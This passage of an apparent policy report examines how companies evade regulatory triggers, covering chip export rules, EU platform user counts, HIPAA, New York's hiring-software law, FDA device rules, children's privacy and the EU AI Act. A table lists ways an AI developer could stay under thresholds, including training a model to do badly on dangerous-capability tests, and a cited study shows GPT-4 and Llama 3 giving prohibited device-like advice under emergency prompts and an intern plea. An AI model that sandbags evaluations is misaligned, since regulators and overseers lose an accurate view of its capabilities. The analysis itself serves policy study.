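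The payroll evidence is more convincing about the spike, but it does not completely overturn the 2.3% estimate, which relies mostly on the shortage of larger companies. Garicano and colleagues got similar results from a version of the payroll data, though they assumed that companies above the threshold obey the law. If about 40% of companies that report more than 49 workers have no works council, the duties must cost less in practice than that assumption implies. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, likewise argue that the true cost may be well below earlier estimates. They found little sign that under-reporting companies grew more slowly than others.

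### Chips designed to fit an export rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it.

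Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The company said openly that the new chip complied with the government's rule. The rule covered only chips that met both its computing and data exchange conditions, so Nvidia only had to reduce data exchange, which was the easier change. It did the same with its next generation. The H100 scored more than three times the computing threshold, but Nvidia could still sell a version called the H800 in China after cutting its data exchange from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

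The slower connection matters when thousands of chips train a model together, so the rule had some effect. But customers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software its engineers wrote to make better use of the slower connections. V3 was the base for the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The revised rule also covered chips with scores as low as 1,600 if they scored at least 5.92 points per square millimetre, because a company could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by joining several small ones. Lighter controls applied to many chips that scored 2,400 or more.

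Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, only about 15% of the H100's score. This time Nvidia had to cut the score sharply to stay under the threshold. However, the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model. The new score was a good measure of a chip's ability to train models, but computing after training was becoming more important. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, but a few months later it agreed to grant these licences.

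These chips are better evidence of intent than a graph showing firms bunched near a legal line, because a single company designed named products around published numbers. They also show how much the choice of number matters, since the same company with the same regulator gave up very little performance under the first rule and most of it under the second.

### Counting users in the European Union

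The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies count their own users and publish the totals. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million in February 2024. That August it gave no new figure, saying only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million, and the *Financial Times* reported that the European Commission was examining whether it had undercounted. Being just below the threshold does not prove that a company is gaming it. Telegram had a legal reason to leave some people out, since the threshold for platforms applies to public features such as channels and not to private messages.

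The German fashion retailer Zalando tried a similar argument in court. It had more than 83 million monthly users but wanted to count only about 30 million, arguing that many visitors bought from Zalando itself rather than from outside sellers on its site. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando had the burden of proof and could not show which visitors had seen only its own offers. If a company could exclude users without evidence, it could easily avoid the threshold.

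Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the danger to society that the law is meant to address. It lost in November 2025, when the court accepted that a marketplace with so many users could expose a large part of the public to illegal products. Meta and TikTok had more success with a narrower complaint about their annual supervision fees, which depend on user numbers. The court annulled the fee decisions in September 2025 because the Commission had set out its method for counting users through the wrong legal procedure. All these disputes were about whom to count or what should follow from the total.

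The Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No AI chatbot had been designated before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI had declared enough users to qualify. It has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks such as illegal content and harm to children's well-being.

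*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains why the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. The law defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT gained that ability when OpenAI connected it to the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of the search function, who are only some of ChatGPT's users. A chatbot with as many users but no web search might not meet the definition.

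OpenAI could not have stayed below the threshold without turning away more than 110 million people, so a user count is hard to game for a service that is already very popular. But a user-count threshold also takes effect late. OpenAI had reported about 120 million search users for the six months to September 2025, well over a year before the duties apply.

### What an AI developer could change cheaply

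In all these cases, companies avoided a threshold most easily when they could lower the number it measures without losing anything their customers wanted. The table applies this idea to AI and lists some changes a developer might try to stay under a threshold.

| Trigger | Changes only the number or label | Changes the product or business |
|---|---|---|
| Data: mostly biological sequences | Add unrelated training data | Leave out the virus sequences |
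| Activity: screening job applicants | Describe the tool as a general assistant | Stop selling it to recruiters |
| Customer: 45 million monthly users | Count only part of the service | Turn users away |
| Capability: score on a test for dangerous skills | Train the model to do badly on the test | Remove the skills |
| Capability: training compute | Leave some of the computing out of the total | Train a weaker model |
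| Developer size: $500 million in revenue | Record some sales a few months later | Sell less |

If "primarily biological" in the 2023 executive order meant more than half of the training data, the virus-sequence laboratory could avoid that label by adding slightly more ordinary text than it has virus sequences. Training would take about twice as much computing and cost roughly $140,000 more, and the model would still learn from every virus sequence. Leaving those sequences out would make the model safer but useless to vaccine designers.

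The activity trigger depends largely on who checks what customers do with a product. A recruiter will probably not buy a product that can't rank applicants, so the maker has to keep that feature. But the maker can call the product a writing assistant and leave the recruiter to discover the feature. A regulator that reads only the product description would repeat the French authorities' mistake with the tax form.

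The French case also suggests a remedy, which is to check what firms report against records they keep for other purposes. The payroll records were accurate because workers' pensions depended on them and employers faced heavy fines for errors. AI developers leave similar records, such as bills for rented chips and accounts given to investors. A developer that understates its computing to a regulator would have to explain why it paid for more. These records are less helpful for data triggers, since an outsider can't tell from a bill what a model was trained on.

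Bunching studies can't supply an equivalent estimate for frontier AI, because there are too few companies. Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks. With only a handful of frontier developers, researchers can't estimate how company sizes would be distributed without the law, and one company just below a threshold may be there by chance. Evidence about individual products, like Nvidia's chips, will probably be more useful. Bunching studies might work for activity and customer triggers that cover thousands of small firms, such as those selling hiring software.

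These studies also measure what a law costs companies and provide very little evidence of how dangerous the avoiders are. That matters less in banking, where a bank with $9.9 billion in assets poses almost the same risk as one with $10.1 billion, and most of the money is in banks far above either. The danger from an AI model need not rise with its size in this way. The virus-sequence model is so far below California's compute threshold that its maker has no reason to avoid the threshold and would never appear in a bunching study, so a regulator could find no avoidance and still miss the most dangerous model.

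## Audits of older rules triggered by data, use or customer

Whether a law applies may depend on who holds a medical record, how an employer uses a score, or what a website's operator knows about a child's age. Many such triggers have no numerical threshold, so researchers and government auditors can't look for firms bunching just below one. They have instead searched employers' websites as a job applicant would, recorded what phone apps transmit, and called a city hotline to see where their complaints ended up.

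### Health records outside the health system

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main American law on medical privacy, covers health data only when the holder is a health-care provider, an insurer, a clearinghouse that processes medical bills, or a contractor working for one of these. Its trigger therefore depends on who holds the data as well as on the type of data. For example, the law protects a blood-test result in a hospital's files but usually not the same result in an app on the patient's phone.

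The US health department (HHS) explains in *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual's request* that HIPAA stops protecting a record once it reaches an outside app at the patient's direction, even if the hospital sent it there.

AI companies now collect medical records directly. Christakis's *The health AI agent rush* compares five products that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched between January and March 2026. Each connects a chatbot to the user's medical records and fitness devices, and in Christakis's reading none operates as a HIPAA-covered entity. All five companies promise not to train their main models on the data, but Christakis points out that this still allows other uses, such as product analytics, and that a company can rewrite its privacy policy at any time.

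Congress wrote HIPAA for hospitals and insurers. App companies came later and were neither, so none of them had to exploit a loophole to stay outside the law. The imagined start-up with the health-advice chatbot is also outside HIPAA, but the law would normally apply if the start-up sold the chatbot to a hospital for use with patients.

Audits of older health apps suggest what companies do in this gap. *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* examined 36 apps for depression and quitting smoking, and found 11 without a privacy policy. According to a later review, *Smartphones in mental health*, 33 of the 36 shared data with another company. The review also describes a test of 24 apps for prescription medicines, in which 19 sent data to 55 outside organisations, which could pass it on to 216 more. Of the 23 apps in *Privacy, Data Sharing, and Data Security Policies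 of Women's mHealth Apps*, 20 shared user data, nine of them without requiring explicit consent. None of these studies measured harm to users, and much of the sharing was probably legal because HIPAA did not apply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has tried to fill the gap with a rule it first issued in 2009. The amended version, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. If someone obtains unsecured data without permission, these companies must tell their customers and the FTC, and sometimes the media.

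For more than a decade the rule had little effect on apps. In September 2021 the Commission announced that the rule covered most of them, a broader reading than companies had expected, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule*. The first cases followed in 2023. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, paid $1.5 million for disclosing users' information to advertisers such as Facebook and Google, and the owner of the period-tracking app Premom paid $100,000, as Healthcare Dive reported. GoodRx's penalty was about 0.2% of its 2022 revenue. In both cases the "breach" was the company's own sharing of data.

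GoodRx paid a federal penalty for something similar to selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), a privacy group's excerpt from a news article, therefore goes too far in repeating the common complaint that no comparable federal rule stops OpenAI from doing so. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the FTC's rule may apply to the new chatbots, and so may state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. But the FTC's rule is about notification and does little to restrict sharing that users have agreed to.

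Washington's law is closer to a true data trigger, since it protects health data held by ordinary companies. That approach is over-inclusive, because a great many businesses hold data that reveals something about a customer's health, including supermarkets that record purchases of pregnancy tests.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

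The trigger is the tool's influence on the decision. Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law applies if an employer bases 34% of its decision on a software score, 33% on an interview and 33% on experience. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, it can argue that the law no longer applies, although almost every applicant would get the same result.

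In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers had 155 students look for evidence that employers were obeying the law. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

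Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits, but the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might be breaking it, but it also might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should. The compliance rate would be about 10% if half of the 267 used covered tools, and 100% if only the 14 did.

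The employers' replies support the view that discretion explains much of the silence. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, rather than just relabeling them, but kept using them elsewhere. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over coverage as "unfettered".

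The sample was limited mostly to companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Auditors compare groups with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

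Such a client may be acting sensibly. The city's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of use could cost up to $547,500. A published audit with a ratio of 0.7 could help applicants bring a discrimination suit that costs the employer much more. The law gives employers who publish bad results no protection from such suits.

A later audit of the city's enforcement found problems even where employers had accepted that the law applied. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the audit, in which the New York State Comptroller examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied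 on complaints from the public, but when the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department has agreed to route complaints properly, and to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews could help with the discretion problem, since a published audit doesn't show how much weight a manager gives to a score. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

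### Medical devices and the maker's intentions

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent mainly from the maker's claims in labels and advertising, but it can also consider the software's design. The maker of such a device may need FDA authorisation before selling it.

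In 2016, Congress exempted programs that support a doctor's judgement and explain the basis for their recommendations so that the doctor can check them. Programs that give a specific diagnosis or an order to treat do not qualify, and neither does software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device.

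General-purpose chatbots fit badly into this scheme because one product can do all of these things. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether instructions could keep a chatbot within the exemption. A journal published the study in 2025 as *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*.

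The researchers used a prompt based on the FDA's criteria to tell OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 that they were not authorised as devices and must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. They then asked each model about a patient in each of five fields of medicine, first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried the plea "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each type of request.

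| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama 3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's score on preventive care is slightly better than it should be, because in four responses the model began to give device-like advice, then deleted the text and replaced it with a refusal.

All the advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained staff, but much of it, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, was what any bystander should do. The experiment shows how easily a chatbot crosses a legal line, but provides little evidence about whether crossing it is dangerous. If a chatbot had followed the prompt and refused to mention naloxone, the patient might have died. The models date from May 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current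 ones.

The more lasting problem is that these answers do not by themselves make a chatbot a medical device. A maker that sells a general assistant can say it never intended the product for diagnosis. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that this defence should fail for ChatGPT Health, because its intended use already includes assessing symptoms and referring people to doctors. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) proposes judging language models by their function and regulating those that behave like therapists as medical devices.

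The FDA recently relaxed its position on wristbands that estimate blood pressure. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes how the agency had warned WHOOP about its wristband, arguing that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease, whatever the company claimed. In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance under which such a wristband can count as a wellness product if it meets several conditions. For example, the maker must not make claims about disease, and the product must not steer users towards particular treatments. The device may suggest that a user see a doctor but may not label a reading abnormal.

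Guidance issued the same day relaxed the rules for doctors' software. For example, the FDA will no longer review a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours still needs review. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance doesn't specify where the line falls between those two cases, and they worry that unvalidated risk scores could harm patients.

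In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. It proposed judging risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how serious the consequences of an error would be. These are better measures of danger than a label, but they apply only after someone has decided that the product is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper leaves that question open. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not even draft guidance. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

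OpenAI reports that 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that the safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health-technology hazard of 2026. An activity trigger based on how customers use a chatbot would cover medical use, while one based on the maker's stated intention may not.

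### Children and the incentive not to know

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children, and to other services only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13.

That test gives services a reason not to learn their users' ages. If a general-audience service learns that a user is 11, it must get her parents' consent or stop collecting her data, but if it never asks her age, it can say that it did not know. Many services instead ask for a date of birth and turn away anyone under 13, which teaches children to enter an earlier birth year. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of parents of 12-year-olds said that their child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum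 age was 13. Many of those parents had helped to set it up.

Regulators have had most success when a company's own documents contradicted its claim not to know. YouTube called itself a general-audience service but told toy companies that it was a leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case. YouTube's sales pitches were useful evidence, like the French payroll records, because YouTube had a commercial reason to be frank in them.

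Outside testing works better for the other half of the law, because anyone can see whether an app has features aimed at children, such as cartoon animals. In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues used an automated system to record what 5,855 popular free children's Android apps transmitted. They found that most were potentially breaking the law, mainly through third-party advertising and analytics code. About 19% sent personal information through code whose own terms prohibited its use in children's apps. The suppliers of that code had made app developers responsible for determining whether their apps were for children, and many developers had evidently ignored that responsibility.

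### Age checks for companion chatbots

Newer laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have the same problem. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to take steps against sexually explicit material and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. These duties apply to users the operator *knows* are minors.

One answer is the GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in October 2025, which would require companion-chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would not let them rely on a typed date of birth. Another is a California law, passed in 2025 and due to start in January 2027, that makes it harder for companies to claim they don't know a user's age. The company behind a phone's operating system will ask for the user's age during set-up and pass an age bracket to apps. An app that receives this signal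 will count as knowing the user's age. The signal is only as accurate as whatever someone typed into the phone, but a parent setting up a child's phone has less reason to lie than the child does.

Evasion is common when age checks are weak. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over. Stricter checks lead to other kinds of evasion. Britain began requiring them for pornography in July 2025. Proton, whose software can make a user appear to be in another country, then reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain had risen by more than 1,400%.

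The best evidence on where people go comes from American states that passed similar laws. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared internet searches in those states with searches elsewhere. Searches for the largest pornography site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for the largest one that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by about 24%. The data don't distinguish teenagers from adults who dislike showing identification, so they can't be used to work out how many children the laws kept out. They suggest that strict checks will lead some users to leave companies that comply for ones that don't. For chatbots, that could mean a site abroad or a model running on the user's own computer.

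Most of the five health chatbots that Christakis compared require users to be at least 18, but the public documents show no consistent, strict age check across them.

### Companies that serve banks

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American regulators can examine the work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank had done it itself. The trigger is a business relationship, which leaves records on both sides. A bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever is earlier. A supplier can hardly deny that it serves a bank, and dropping all its bank customers to avoid an inspection would rarely make sense.

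A trigger based on customers' legal status can miss suppliers that pose the same danger as a bank's suppliers. Credit unions take deposits and make loans much as banks do, but their federal regulator has had no power to examine their suppliers since a temporary law expired at the end of 2001. In late 2023 a ransomware attack on one technology supplier caused outages at about 60 credit unions.

Oversight can also be weak where a rule does apply. In 2017 the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, reviewed 48 technology contracts at 19 banks. Most of the contracts did not clearly state what the supplier had to do after a cyberattack or a breakdown.

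If a software company builds a loan-processing product on another company's AI model and sells it to banks, the regulator will see the software company's contract with each bank. The model's developer may have no contract with any bank, even though one fault in its model could affect hundreds of them.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Developers without their own data centres rent chips from cloud companies, so a government could look for dangerous projects by making those companies identify their customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American computers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

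The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to collect and verify names, addresses, payment details and other information from foreign customers. In practice, they would have had to check every customer, because a company can't tell which ones are foreign without asking. The Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule. Trump then rescinded the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the AI reports, but left the 2021 order in place.

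There is no final rule from those four years to audit, so the closest evidence is a test of firms that set up companies for customers. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for an untraceable company. Under international standards, the firms should identify their customers. They did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and asked for no identity documents at all in 22%.

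This is a direct problem for a trigger based on nationality, because a foreign group that buys an American shell company can rent chips as an American customer, and the cloud company's paperwork will look correct. Large cloud companies probably have better compliance staff than the firms in that experiment, but they would be checking documents that such firms had helped create. The AI reports would not have covered the virus-sequence laboratory even if it were foreign, because they concerned large models and cyberattacks.

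### What an outsider can verify

The regimes differ most in who holds the evidence that settles whether the law applies.

| Rule | Fact that decides coverage | Who decides first | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Whether the holder is a provider, insurer, clearinghouse or contractor | The holder | Licences, billing and contracts |
| FTC breach rule | Whether an app keeps personal health records | The app's maker | The app's features and the data it transmits |
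| New York hiring law | How much weight the employer gives a score | The employer | Almost nothing without access to hiring records |
| Medical devices | What the maker intends the product for | The maker | Advertising and the product's answers |
| Children's privacy | Whether the service is aimed at children, or knows a user is one | The operator | The content, but not what the operator knows |
| Bank suppliers | Whether a bank uses the service | The bank, which must notify its regulator | Contracts, if the outsider is a regulator |
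| Proposed cloud checks | Whether the customer is foreign | The cloud company | Identity documents, which may conceal the real owner |

Self-description matters most under the New York law, the device rules and the "actual knowledge" test. Under each, a company can change its legal position by changing what it writes down, claims or asks, without changing the product. HIPAA and the bank-supplier law depend on facts that are much harder to disguise.

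But a trigger that is easy to verify can still be the wrong one. HIPAA's trigger works reliably but misses most consumer health apps, whereas New York's depends on how far the software influenced the decision, which is what matters to a rejected applicant. Lawmakers who want the better-targeted trigger have to create the evidence needed to verify it. New York could require every large employer that uses hiring software to file a short public statement, even if the employer considers itself exempt, in which case it would have to say why. Failing to file would then be a publicly visible violation, and investigators could check the stated reasons against the software company's invoices and the employer's hiring records.

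## How the EU AI Act decides what it covers

The EU AI Act has a filing requirement that New York lacks. A company that sells software for a use the Act lists as high-risk, but considers its own product exempt, must write down its reasons and register the product in an EU database. The rest of the Act uses all four triggers.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. AI systems are finished products, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and many of them run on general-purpose models. A system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use, and the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. General-purpose models enter the strictest tier mainly because of their capabilities, and their developers must then test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act also bans a few practices and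 requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. When it drafted the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

| Trigger | Where the Act uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Profiling of individuals | Rules out the exemption from the high-risk list |
| Data | Quality, size and type of training data | Helps the Commission decide whether a model belongs in the strictest tier |
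| Activity | Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses | Makes a system high-risk |
| Customer | Police, border agencies and other public bodies | Makes some uses high-risk only for these customers |
| Customer | 45 million monthly users | Can move supervision of a system to the Commission |
| Capability | Abilities that match the most advanced models | Puts a model in the strictest tier |

### Products that already have safety laws

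Article 6, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its current form, builds partly on older product law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission reads Article 6 as requiring both conditions. Most manufacturers can easily tell whether their systems meet them, because they already know whether their products need an outside assessment.

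The start-up with the health-advice chatbot would find it harder to tell whether its product is high-risk. EU law requires an outside assessment of most software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, so marketing the chatbot for diagnosis would make it high-risk. Marketing the same chatbot as a source of wellness tips probably would not. The American device rules have the same weakness, because they also depend on how the maker markets the product.

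In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control. For example, the definition would normally exclude lift software that groups passengers by floor to save time, but would include software that detects a person in the doorway. The maker decides what its software is for, but a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as factory robots, out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

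### The list of uses

Annex III lists further high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries are specific. For example, a bank's program for scoring borrowers is high-risk, but its program for detecting financial fraud is not, even if it mistakenly freezes a customer's account.

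Some entries on the list depend on the customer as well as the use. A program that assesses the reliability of evidence counts as high-risk if its maker intends it for the police, but the list has no entry for the same program sold to a private law firm.

A list of named uses makes it clear whether the Act covers a familiar product, but it misses unfamiliar ones. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. A chatbot that acts as a friend to lonely teenagers fits none of the areas, so adding it would probably take new legislation. The list also omits vaccine research, so it doesn't cover the laboratory with the virus-sequence model.

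### The exemption that companies assess themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The maker must also show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment.

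Suppose a company sells two tools to recruiters. One converts every CV to the same layout, and is probably exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. The other ranks the applicants, and cannot be exempt because a recruitment tool that profiles people is always high-risk. Under EU law, profiling includes using personal data automatically to predict how well someone will work.

The Act's rule improves on New York's law because the ranking tool stays high-risk no matter how little weight an employer gives its scores. The vaguer test of material influence still applies to software that does not evaluate individuals, such as a tool that helps a judge search case law.

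The company makes this assessment itself before the product goes on sale, without needing anyone's approval. National authorities can later ask to see the document, and can fine a company that misclassified a product to avoid the rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register exempt products, but negotiators restored it in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The final Omnibus removed two entries from the registration form, including a short summary of the company's grounds, so the public will learn which of the four conditions a company relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies.

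Under Article 49, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the restricted sections of the database, which hold entries on policing and migration. Member states register high-risk systems for critical infrastructure themselves.

The filing duty has a larger gap because it applies only to companies that accept that their product has a listed use. A company that denies this altogether files nothing, much like the New York employers that posted no audit.

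### What the maker says the product is for

Almost every entry in Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose. According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidance requires companies to describe that purpose consistently in all their materials and to describe the different uses of a product that has several. A company therefore can't tell recruiters that its tool screens applicants while calling it a writing assistant in the manual.

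If a recruiter uses a general AI assistant to rank applicants without any encouragement from the assistant's maker, Article 25 makes the recruiter the system's legal provider, with all the duties of a manufacturer. The original maker must normally give the recruiter documentation, explain known faults and provide technical access. Under the Omnibus, the maker is exempt from those duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave a small recruitment agency responsible for a product it did not build and cannot inspect. Adding that sentence takes almost no effort and does not make applicants safer, so this is one of the easiest parts of the Act to exploit.

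The Omnibus itself contains a better model. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers systems whose design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the maker has adequate safeguards. A disclaimer is not a defence. Companies have less certainty under this approach, because they have to judge which misuse is foreseeable and which safeguards a regulator will accept.

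A company can also avoid the high-risk requirements by lawfully selling one unit of a system before they take effect. It can then keep selling that design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The requirements for listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later. Keeping a design unchanged is difficult for software that needs frequent updates, but the exception still gives companies a reason to put off large improvements, including improvements to safety.

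### Sorting real products into the categories

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to sort 106 AI systems used in business into the Act's risk categories. Its report *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not place the remaining 40%, or about 42 systems. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how regulators settled the unclear cases, which mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

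The 40% figure is now a poor guide to the Act, because appliedAI worked from three competing drafts while legislators were still negotiating. The systems also came from a library of business examples, which may not resemble the market as a whole. But the study shows that experts with time to study a product can fail to classify it, and the areas they found difficult are all still in Annex III.

appliedAI's sister institute has since extended the work. Its collection had grown to 641 classified systems by the time of the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). For the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, researchers used a language model, with manual checks, to classify 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest product. A start-up with nine harmless products and one hiring tool would count as high-risk under that method, so it measures how many companies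 the rules affect and not how many systems.

Companies will mostly have to do this sorting without such a team. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, point out that it takes legal, technical and industry knowledge, and that researchers have rarely studied how practitioners manage it. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) appeared in May, and the consultation ended on 23 June, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were still drafts when the Omnibus became law in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Misclassifying a system could eventually cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

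### General-purpose models and the 10^25 presumption

The Act's first test for a model is whether it is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's draft guidelines based this test on a compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the ability to generate text or images, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final version kept this combination but raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). At Heim and Koessler's prices, the change raised the computing cost of reaching the threshold from about $7,000 to about $70,000.

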